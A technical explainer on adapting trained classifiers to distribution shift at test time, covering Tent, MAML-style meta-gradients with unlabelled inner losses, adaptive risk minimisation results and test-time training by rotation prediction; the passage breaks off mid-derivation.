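# Adapting a trained model to distribution shift at test time by meta-gradients on feature and output layers

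## Distribution shift and what can be adjusted without labels

Training sets a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions match the labels (the correct answers) on the training examples. Good results on those examples carry over to new ones only if both come from the same distribution. In practice they often don't, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a disease spreads, and accuracy then drops, sometimes steeply. Test-time adaptation methods respond by changing some of the parameters while the model is in use. The new data usually come without labels, so these methods can't calculate the error rate and must optimize some other quantity. Some researchers also prepare the model for these adjustments during training, using meta-gradients, which measure how a parameter affects the model's error after the adjustment rather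 than before it.

### How data shift

An input $x$, such as a photograph, has a label $y$, such as the animal in it. The model learns from a source domain, with distribution $p_S(x,y)$, and is then applied to a target domain, with distribution $p_T(x,y)$. Distribution shift means that these distributions differ. Each can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input, or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, the class frequencies times the distribution of inputs within each class.

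The two most familiar shifts each change one factor and leave its partner alone.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, but the probability of a label given an input does not, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. For example, if a wildlife survey switches to cameras that render colours differently, the new photographs as a group look unlike the old ones, but the correct label for a photograph of a deer is still "deer".

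Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$ while $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of a clinic's patients had the disease. In January, the same classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but it is more common, so a patient with a given symptom is more likely to have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people show a symptom. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the symptom has a 0.9% chance of having the disease when 0.1% of patients are sick, and a 32% chance when 5% are. A classifier that still relies on the old frequencies will underestimate the disease in doubtful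 cases, so Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in their example is above 5%.

Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift and covariate shift can both hold when the input fully determines the label (*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021)).

Real shifts often mix the two. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes photographs of 182 animal species from motion-activated cameras, with some cameras held back for testing. The lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and relative frequency of the animals all vary between cameras. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses one such mixture, in which the ratio $p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$ is a function of $x$ multiplied by a function of $y$. A shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Not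 every shift has this form, and Tasche states that without any assumption about how the domains relate, unlabelled target data do not support meaningful predictions of the labels.

### Changing a model in use

The most direct remedy for a shift is to fine-tune the model on labelled examples from the target domain. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) cites the expense of labelling and retraining as the reason to look for alternatives. Labels also take time to collect, and the model usually has to keep making predictions in the meantime.

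A developer can instead train one robust model in advance, on data varied enough to cover the conditions it is likely to meet, and then freeze it. This needs no target data. But a frozen model cannot recover when the target domain falls outside what its developers anticipated, as Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*.

Test-time adaptation falls between these options, because it uses data from the target domain, as fine-tuning does, but only the inputs. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) reserve the name "fully test-time adaptation" for the strictest case, in which the method has only the trained model and the unlabelled inputs. This case is common enough, since a company may distribute a model without its training data to protect privacy or profit, or because the data are too large to send.

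A typical update looks like an ordinary training step with a different loss. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters when batch $x_t$ arrives, then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t).$$

Here $L$ is the unlabelled loss, computed from the inputs and the model's own output. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which small parameter changes raise $L$ fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The adaptation rate $\alpha$ sets how far they move. The goal is to reduce the supervised loss, which is the prediction error measured against labels, but the formula does not include it.

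The formula describes online adaptation, in which each batch starts from the parameters left by the previous one. Episodic adaptation resets the model to its original parameters $\theta_0$ before each batch, so the adapted parameters are $\theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_0)$. Online adaptation accumulates both useful changes and mistakes, whereas episodic adaptation discards both after each batch. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) treats this choice as independent of how much data each update uses, so a method can adapt to one image and keep the change indefinitely, or adapt to a large batch and then discard the result.

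### Features, normalisation and the prediction head

It is convenient to think of a classification network as two parts. The first and larger part turns the input into features, a list of numbers that summarise what matters for the task. The second part, the prediction head, turns the features into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts logits $a_1,\dots,a_C$ into probabilities that add up to one:

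$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{a_k}}.$$

The type of shift suggests which part of the model to adjust. A new camera changes the features, so the obvious fix is a feature layer, a small set of parameters that rescales, shifts or normalises the numbers passing through the first part of the model. When class frequencies change but the inputs within each class do not, an output layer is the obvious choice, for example one that adds a correction to each class's logit.

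Many image networks already contain suitable feature layers, because they use batch normalisation. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced the technique to speed up training, and one large image classifier matched its earlier performance with it in 7% of the training steps. The layer handles each channel of the network (roughly, the responses to one learned visual pattern) separately, in two operations:

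$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta.$$

The first operation subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The second applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$. Training learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the loss, whereas $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are statistics of the data. During training, the layer computes these statistics from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. After training, it normally uses the running averages, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

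Under covariate shift, those averages no longer match the data. If the new camera changes a channel's typical response, subtracting the old mean no longer centres it, and every later layer receives inputs in a different range from the one it was trained on. One fix is to replace the stored averages with $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ computed from the target batch. This requires no labels or gradients, because the new statistics come from the same forward pass as the predictions.

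### Entropy and calibration

Adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is harder, because it takes a loss. The simplest candidate is the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c,$$

which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all the classes are equally likely. With ten classes and natural logarithms the maximum is about 2.3.

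Entropy measures a classifier's confidence, which may or may not be justified. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Accuracy counts only how often the top class is right. For example, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 0.83. Tripling the logits changes the probabilities to about 95%, 5% and 0.2% and lowers the entropy to 0.21. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but a classifier that was calibrated before is now badly overconfident.

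A method that lowers entropy therefore relies on more confident predictions being correct more often on the target data. For this reason, Niu and colleagues list a reasonably calibrated source model among the conditions for using entropy as a loss.

### Tent, a method with no preparation

Tent, short for "test entropy", starts with a classifier trained in the ordinary way and discards the stored means and variances in its normalisation layers. When a batch of target images arrives, each of these layers computes fresh statistics during the forward pass. Tent then averages the entropy of the network's predictions over the batch and takes a small gradient step to reduce it, updating only the normalisation layers' scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. By default, the new values take effect from the next batch, because running the current one through the network again would require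 extra computation.

Wang and colleagues deliberately restrict the update to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, less than 1% of the parameters, because the weights are the only record of what the model learned once the training data is gone. They found that updating all the weights never beat leaving the model unchanged. Sharing the update across a batch also matters, because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely.

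Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on deliberately corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and supervised loss. Their main tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the CIFAR-10-C test with a different network. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at the worst severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

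| Test | No adaptation | New batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha | 43.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues adapted to the test set before making the predictions they scored, while Guha Majumdar and Saha scored predictions as each batch arrived. Guha Majumdar and Saha also restarted from the original model for each corruption and severity. Still, in all three rows, adaptation removes a large part of the error, and more than four fifths of that improvement comes from replacing the stale statistics. The entropy step, the only part that involves a loss, adds two to five percentage points to the improvement.

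That smaller part can still be useful. On ImageNet-C, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, new statistics alone gave 49.9% error and Tent gave 44.0%. The best robust training method that Wang and colleagues compared, which combined adversarial noise with restyled images, gave 47.4%. Training on adversarial noise alone gave 50.2%, but it beat Tent on noise corruptions, the one kind of shift it was meant to handle.

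The entropy step also matters more in networks without batch normalisation. *MixTTA* (2026) describes Tent's update as applying equally to group and layer normalisation, which many newer networks use. Those layers compute their statistics separately for each input, so they have no stored averages to replace, and Tent only adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

Across CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues measured a weak positive rank correlation (0.22) between the change in entropy and the change in supervised loss. In the 2026 repeat, Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of 75 combinations of corruption and severity. This is perhaps unsurprising, because ordinary training optimizes for accurate predictions with fixed parameters and does not ensure that a later step to reduce entropy will move $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in a useful direction.

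One response is to change the training, as in an earlier approach called test-time training. The model learns its main task alongside a second task that needs no human labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated, and then continues with the second task on the target data. Because the two tasks share features, progress on one is more likely to help the other, but nothing in the training checks whether it does. Meta-learning offers a way to check. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, point to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps on a few examples produce a good model for a new task. In MAML's original form, those steps use labels, which leaves the question of whether a model can be trained so that a step taken without labels reliably lowers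 the error.

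## How the meta-gradient is computed

MAML has the two loops that test-time adaptation needs, but both use labels. In one test in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), the model has to distinguish five kinds of object that were absent from its training, given one labelled photograph of each. Each choice of five kinds is a separate task.

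The inner loop starts from the current parameters $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps on a few examples from a task to get adapted parameters $\theta'$. The outer loop measures the error of $\theta'$ on new examples from the same task, then changes $\theta$ so that adapting from it gives a lower error. Training repeats this over many tasks and keeps only $\theta$.

Finn and colleagues first tried the idea on sine waves of different amplitudes and phases. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way could not adjust to a new wave from five points, because the waves in its training data had different outputs for the same input. The meta-trained network could, and it inferred the rest of the wave even when all five points lay in one half of the input range. In the photograph test, meta-training reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary training followed by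 fine-tuning and 20% for guessing.

### Replacing the labelled inner loss

MAML's inner step requires labels, so a deployed model without them can't take it. But the inner and outer loops can use different losses. In *Optimization Encoders*, van Herten, Ben Haddou and colleagues (2026) point out that the inner loss must be computable from what is available at test time, while the outer loss can use information that exists only during training. In their system, the inner loop fits a compact description to an image or a 3D shape by reconstructing it, and the outer loop can use class labels.

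So let the inner step use an unlabelled loss $L_u$ and the outer loop a supervised loss $\ell$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_u(\theta), \qquad J(\theta,\alpha) = \ell(\theta').$$

The meta-gradient is the gradient of $J$, the supervised loss after adaptation, with respect to the quantities that training can change.

To find it, move $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$. The adapted parameters move by $\delta$ too, but the gradient $\nabla L_u$ also changes, because the step now starts from a different place. To first order it changes by $\nabla^2 L_u(\theta)\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 L_u$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Altogether, $\theta'$ moves by $(I - \alpha\nabla^2 L_u(\theta))\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying the chain rule, and using the fact that the Hessian is symmetric, gives

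$$\nabla_\theta J = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_u(\theta)\big)\,\nabla \ell(\theta').$$

The right factor is the ordinary supervised gradient, evaluated at the adapted parameters, and the left factor converts it into a gradient for the starting parameters.

The first-order approximation leaves out the Hessian:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \nabla \ell(\theta').$$

This still evaluates the supervised loss after the step, but it treats the step itself as a fixed displacement that doesn't depend on $\theta$.

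The adaptation rate has a gradient as well. Raising $\alpha$ by a small amount moves $\theta'$ further along $-\nabla L_u(\theta)$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} = -\,\nabla L_u(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta').$$

Training can therefore learn $\alpha$ along with $\theta$, and can learn a separate rate for each layer if the developer wants one.

### A worked example

Suppose one feature averages 0 in the source domain, and a new camera raises it by 2 in every image. A feature layer adds an offset $b$ to the feature. The offset starts at 0, and the right value for this camera is −2.

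The model has only a batch of unlabelled images, in which the feature averages 2.4 instead of the true shift of 2 because the batch is small. A reasonable unlabelled loss is half the squared distance of the corrected batch mean from zero, $L_u = \tfrac12(2.4+b)^2$. The supervised loss is $\ell = \tfrac12(2+b')^2$, which is lowest when the offset cancels the true shift. In a real classifier, this would be the prediction error on labelled images. Let $\alpha = 0.5$.

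The gradient of the unlabelled loss at $b=0$ is 2.4, so the inner step gives

$$b' = 0 - 0.5 \times 2.4 = -1.2.$$

The supervised loss falls from 2 to $\tfrac12(0.8)^2 = 0.32$. Its gradient at the adapted offset is $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$, and the second derivative of $L_u$ is 1. The meta-gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b} = (1 - 0.5\times 1)\times 0.8 = 0.4, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} = -\,2.4\times 0.8 = -1.92.$$

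The first-order approximation for $b$ would be 0.8, which has the same sign as the exact meta-gradient but is twice as large. They differ because lowering the starting offset also shortens the inner step, so if $b$ falls by 0.1, $b'$ falls by only 0.05.

With only this camera, training could learn a better starting offset. Suppose a second camera lowers the feature by 2 and has a batch mean of −2.4. Its gradient for $b$ is −0.4, which cancels the first camera's, while its gradient for $\alpha$ is again −1.92. No fixed offset suits both cameras, but a larger step does. The outer loop therefore leaves $b$ at 0 and raises $\alpha$ towards 0.83, where the step produces the correct offset for either camera. If $\alpha$ reached 1, the first camera's offset would overshoot to −2.4 and the gradient for $\alpha$ would change sign, to +0.96.

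### Agreement between the two losses

The inner product in the gradient for $\alpha$ measures whether the two losses agree about which way to move the parameters. For a small step,

$$\ell(\theta') \approx \ell(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_u(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta).$$

If the gradients of the unlabelled and supervised losses point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive, and a step that lowers the unlabelled loss also lowers the supervised loss. If the inner product is zero, the step leaves the supervised loss unchanged to first order, and if it is negative, the supervised loss rises. Ordinary training does not constrain this inner product, so Wu, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization*, add a meta-training stage after their model has learned a main task and an unlabelled side task together.

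Taking the gradient of the approximation above shows what meta-training does about it. The outer loop lowers $\ell(\theta)$ and raises the inner product at the same time. By the product rule, it can raise the inner product by changing the supervised gradient or by changing the unlabelled one:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \nabla\ell - \alpha\,\nabla^2\ell\,\nabla L_u - \alpha\,\nabla^2 L_u\,\nabla\ell.$$

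The first-order approximation keeps the second term, which is hidden inside $\nabla\ell(\theta')$, and discards the third.

In MAML, the first-order approximation hardly affects accuracy. With one example per class, Finn and colleagues got 48.1% with the first-order version and 48.7% with the full gradient. With five examples, they got 63.2% and 63.1%. They suggest that networks of this kind are close to linear locally, so their second derivatives are small. Another possible reason is that MAML uses the same kind of loss in both loops, on random samples from the same task. The second and third terms are then equal on average, so dropping one mostly weakens the push towards agreement. With an unlabelled inner loss the two terms can differ, so MAML's result is weak evidence for that case.

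According to van Herten and colleagues, the first-order approximation typically gives substantially worse reconstructions in their field, because the outer loss can no longer influence how the inner steps build the description. The problem is worse if the unlabelled loss has its own learned parameters $\phi$. These affect the outcome only through the inner gradient, so their meta-gradient is $-\alpha\,(\partial^2 L_u/\partial\phi\,\partial\theta)\,\nabla\ell(\theta')$. Every term contains a second derivative, so the first-order version sets the meta-gradient to zero and $\phi$ is never updated. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, add that first-order MAML has no guarantee of global convergence.

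Other methods use the same inner product for different purposes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a method with no test-time step, which trains a fixed model so that the gradients from different source domains have a large inner product, in the hope that what helps in one domain will help in another. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), a generator writes practice examples for a task, and the inner loop trains on them, weighting each one. The derivative of the outer loss with respect to a weight is again an inner product, and the generator is rewarded for examples whose weight, if increased, would lower that loss.

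A low value of $J$ does not prove that the adaptation step is useful, since $J$ also falls when the starting parameters are better. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a finding that MAML's early layers barely change in the inner loop. This suggests that MAML mainly learned features that suit many tasks, rather than an ability to change quickly. Scoring the same model before and after the step would show whether the step helps.

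### Memory and computing time

The formula uses the Hessian only in a product with one vector, $\nabla\ell(\theta')$. Standard software can compute that product by differentiating through the gradient calculation, without forming the full matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million adapted parameters. In MAML with one inner step, this takes an extra backward pass through the network, and leaving it out made the computation about 33% faster.

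Costs grow with the number of inner steps. For $K$ steps, the meta-gradient contains one factor per step:

$$\nabla_\theta J = (I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla\ell(\theta_K),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of $L_u$ at the parameters after $k$ steps. The program has to work backwards through all of them, so computing time rises in proportion to $K$. Memory does too in a naive implementation, which stores every step's activations (the intermediate values inside the network). Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, describe the usual remedy, called checkpointing. The program stores only the parameters from each step and recomputes the activations when it needs them.

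Kemaev and colleagues also found that the standard way of computing the Hessian products uses more memory than necessary. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a program can differentiate in a different order and still get the exact meta-gradient without storing the activations of the inner backward pass. On language models, this cut the memory for temporary values by about 75% in most configurations and by more than 90% in the best ones. It cut running time by a median of 12% and a maximum of 25%.

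Adapting only a few parameters, as Tent does, keeps the stored parameter copies very small. It saves much less activation memory if some of those parameters are near the input, because gradients still have to pass back through every later layer.

Meta-gradients are now practical for fairly large models. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters that continue to train on a text as they process it, by predicting each next word. In a small preliminary experiment, they removed the attention mechanism that normally gives such a model access to earlier words. Test-time steps barely helped a model with ordinary starting parameters, but the same steps brought a model with meta-trained parameters close to the performance of one with full attention.

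In the large models, Tandon and colleagues updated only one type of layer, in the last quarter of the network. They froze the normalisation layers, which Tent adapts, because changing them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. Their setting was also easier than most test-time adaptation because the text itself contains the next words to be predicted. The inner and outer loops can therefore minimise the same loss, so there is no question of whether lowering the inner loss also lowers the outer one.

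### Adaptive risk minimisation

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2021) introduced ARM, the best-known attempt to meta-train image classifiers to adapt without labels. Its motivating example is a handwriting recogniser applied to a new user. One of the user's characters could be a "2" with a loop or a double-storey "a". The user's other characters, though unlabelled, show that it is an "a", because this person writes every clear "2" without a loop.

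ARM makes two assumptions. The training data must come divided into domains, such as users or cameras, and test inputs must arrive in batches from one domain. An adaptation procedure $h$, which may have parameters $\phi$ of its own, takes the classifier's parameters and $K$ unlabelled inputs and returns adapted parameters. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_k,y_k)\sim p(\cdot\mid z)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi),$$

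where $z$ is a training domain chosen at random and $g$ is the classifier. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a training domain.
2. Draw $K$ labelled examples from that domain only.
3. Adapt the classifier to the $K$ inputs, ignoring the labels.
4. Score the adapted classifier on the same $K$ examples, now with the labels, and update $\theta$ and $\phi$ by the gradient of that score.

At test time only the third part remains. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the method, training simulates both the shift and the adaptation. The post also notes that methods such as Tent have the advantage of working on models that someone else has already trained.

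Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of $h$. In the context version, a second network maps each input to a vector, and the classifier receives the average of these vectors over the batch as an additional input. The batch-normalisation version computes fresh statistics from each batch, as Tent does, but the classifier was also trained this way, on batches that each came from a single domain. In the learned-loss version, a small network converts the classifier's logits for each input into one number. $L_u$ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of these numbers over the batch, and $h$ takes a gradient step on it.

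Only the learned-loss version of ARM has an inner gradient step, so only that version needs the meta-gradient derived above. The context and batch-normalisation versions adapt in the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Much of the evidence for ARM therefore supports training a model for the conditions in which it will adapt, rather than meta-gradients in particular.

### What ARM achieved

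Zhang and colleagues built four tests. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees. Each angle is a domain, and the largest angles have very few training images. FEMNIST contains characters from many writers, and the test writers do not appear in the training data. For CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, they trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst domain, then the average over all domains.

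| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adaptation | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Ordinary training, new batch statistics | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| ARM, context | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM, batch normalisation | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
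| ARM, learned loss | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |
| Learned loss, mixed training batches | 79.9 / 95.0 | 64.1 / 80.8 | 60.9 / 71.3 | 21.6 / 32.6 |

The largest gain is on rotated MNIST, where the learned-loss version raises worst-case accuracy from 74.5% to 88.9%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the learned loss but drew each training batch from all the domains together, worst-case accuracy was only 79.9% (last row of the table). Most of the improvement therefore depends on training with batches that each come from one domain. However, the test angles all occur in the training data, so this tests how well the model handles rare domains rather than new ones.

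FEMNIST does have new domains, and the context version's gains there are smaller but still substantial. On CIFAR-10-C, new batch statistics alone account for most of the worst-case improvement, and ARM adds about a point.

On Tiny ImageNet-C, the learned loss improved worst-case accuracy over no adaptation but lowered average accuracy from 41.9% to 35.7%. The average was even lower with mixed batches, so the learned loss, rather than the use of domain batches, probably caused the drop. The learned loss is the only one of ARM's three versions that takes a true inner gradient step, and it had the best result of the three on the easiest images but the worst on the hardest.

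The results on the natural shifts in WILDS are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested only the batch-normalisation version on these datasets. Zhong, Chi and colleagues ran the other two versions for *Meta-DMoE* (2022), using the published code with its default settings, so more tuning might have improved those results. The table shows accuracy for animal photographs (iWildCam), tumour identification (Camelyon17), medical images of cells under different treatments (RxRx1) and satellite images (FMoW, worst case).

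| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adaptation | 71.6 | 70.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Ordinary training, new batch statistics | 46.4 | 88.6 | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| ARM, batch normalisation | 70.3 | 87.2 | 31.2 | 24.6 |
| ARM, context | 70.5 | 84.2 | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| ARM, learned loss | 71.4 | 84.2 | 24.3 | 22.1 |

On Camelyon17, ARM's batch-normalisation version gains 17 points over no adaptation, but using new batch statistics without meta-training does just as well. On iWildCam, using new batch statistics severely hurts an ordinary model's performance. Meta-training recovers nearly all of the drop, but the result is still no better than the unadapted model. RxRx1 is the only one of the four datasets where the batch-normalisation version beats both no adaptation and new batch statistics without meta-training.

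ARM fails most clearly on FMoW, where all three versions score well below the baseline. Adapting an ordinary model with new statistics lowers its score by only two points, while ARM's version of the same adaptation lowers the score by nearly eight, so the harm must come mainly from the changed training.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptation can add little on many benchmarks, because the same labelling rule holds in every domain and a fixed model can learn it. ARM should help when the right label depends on the domain, as with the ambiguous "2", and the inputs reveal which domain it is. This explanation fits FEMNIST well. It could also explain why ARM might fail to help on DomainNet, a benchmark of photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture, but it doesn't explain why ARM scores about five points lower than ordinary training there. Zhong and colleagues list ARM at 35.5% and ordinary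 training at 40.9%.

Both of ARM's assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. When test images arrived one at a time, the context and batch-normalisation versions came close to their usual accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C within 50 images. In the 2020 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tried the context version on rotated MNIST without domain labels, using groups that another model had found in the data, and kept about half of the gain in worst-case accuracy.

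### Adapting and scoring on the same batch

ARM adapts to a batch and scores the result on the same batch, a choice that later drew criticism. MAML adapts on some examples and scores the result on others. If it used the same ones for both, the inner step could pass the labels along, and the model could do well in training without learning the task. Zhang and colleagues reasoned in 2020 that ARM doesn't have this problem because its inner step never uses labels. They added that scoring on the same batch matches their test conditions, in which the model adapts to a batch and then predicts that batch's labels.

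Wu and colleagues object that this trains the model to adapt to one batch rather than to the distribution it came from. In the worked example, the batch mean of 2.4 includes a sampling error of 0.4, while the outer loss uses the true shift of 2, which a large separate sample would closely estimate. An outer loss computed from the same batch could include the same error and become $\tfrac12(2.4+b')^2$. The gradient for $\alpha$ would then be −2.88 instead of −1.92, and training would raise $\alpha$ to 1, where the offset cancels the batch mean and overshoots the true shift.

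Whether this matters depends on how the model will be used. If it predicts only for the batch it adapted to, fitting that batch's peculiarities may be harmless or even helpful. Wu and colleagues consider a different case, in which someone installs a wildlife camera, adapts the model once to a few images and then uses it for everything the camera records. Tent's default is closer to this second case, since each update affects predictions only from the next batch onward.

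The remedy is to go back to MAML's arrangement. From each training domain, draw an unlabelled support set $S$ and a separate labelled query set $Q$, and use

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_u(\theta;S), \qquad J = \ell(\theta';Q).$$

The derivation of the meta-gradient is unchanged, but the inner product is now between gradients from different examples, so it is positive only if what the model learns from one example also applies to another.

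In 2022, Zhong and colleagues trained a system this way, with a separate expert network for each group of source domains. Another network combines the experts' features for the unlabelled images, and the inner step moves a student network's features towards the combined features. The system adapts once per domain. It scored 77.2% on iWildCam and 35.4% on FMoW's worst case, better than ordinary training and every version of ARM. On RxRx1 it scored 29.8%, slightly below ARM's best. Wu and colleagues used a single network, adapted only the scale and shift in its normalisation layers, and kept the source means and variances. They report a macro F1 score on iWildCam 9.7 points above ARM's. Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

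These gains are encouraging, but they can't all be attributed to using separate batches. Zhong and colleagues also added the expert networks, and their accuracy on iWildCam rose from 70.4% with two experts to 77.2% with ten. Wu and colleagues changed both the unlabelled loss and which parameters are adapted. A fair test would train the same model twice, with the same loss and adapted layers, and change only whether the outer loop evaluates it on the batch it has just adapted to or on a separate one.

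## The unlabelled loss that drives the update

Meta-training can prepare a model to benefit from an unlabelled loss, but a developer has to choose the loss first. The loss should be hard to lower except by doing something that also helps with the main task, such as recognising an object's shape in unfamiliar lighting, because gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in the loss whether or not the predictions improve.

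### Predicting an image's rotation

The loss can come from a second task, as in test-time training. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to recognise the angle.

The network is shaped like a Y, with a shared stem that turns the image into features, one branch that classifies the object and another that predicts the angle by which the image was rotated. Training minimises the sum of the two branches' losses. At test time, the program makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of one unlabelled image and updates the stem with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. The object branch then classifies the image from the new features. Predicting that a photograph of a horse is upside down requires features that pick out the legs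 or head despite noise or fog, and the same features help to identify the horse.

This worked when the rotation task was neither trivial nor impossible. On frames from videos, test-time steps raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes. Most of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation angle. Others showed the plane in open sky, where even a person often couldn't tell which way was up.

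### When a small step helps

Sun and colleagues also proved a condition under which a step on the second task lowers the supervised loss. The condition combines the gradient agreement described in the previous section with a specific step size.

The theorem assumes that the supervised loss $\ell$ is convex and $\beta$-smooth in the parameters. Smoothness means that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. It also assumes that the gradients of both losses have norm at most $G$. If $\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_u(\theta) > \epsilon > 0$ on a test example, one step with $\alpha = \epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers $\ell$ on that example.

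To see why, note that smoothness limits how far $\ell$ can rise above its straight-line approximation:

$$\ell(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_u) \le \ell(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla L_u + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\alpha^2\|\nabla L_u\|^2 < \ell(\theta) - \alpha\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\alpha^2G^2.$$

The term $\alpha\epsilon$ is the gain from agreement, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that gain. Curvature matters less as the step shrinks, because its term scales with $\alpha^2$. At the theorem's step size, the loss falls by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$, and any step less than twice that size also lowers the loss.

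The main obstacle to applying this version of the argument is that computing $\nabla\ell$ requires the label. The non-convexity of neural networks is a smaller problem because the argument never uses convexity. Without the label, the condition can't be used to decide whether a deployed model should take the step, although it can explain a success afterwards.

A small linear example shows what agreement involves. Suppose a network computes features $Ax$, predicts $v\cdot Ax$ for the main task and $w\cdot Ax$ for the second, and uses squared loss for both. If the two predictions miss their targets by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the inner product of the gradients with respect to $A$ is

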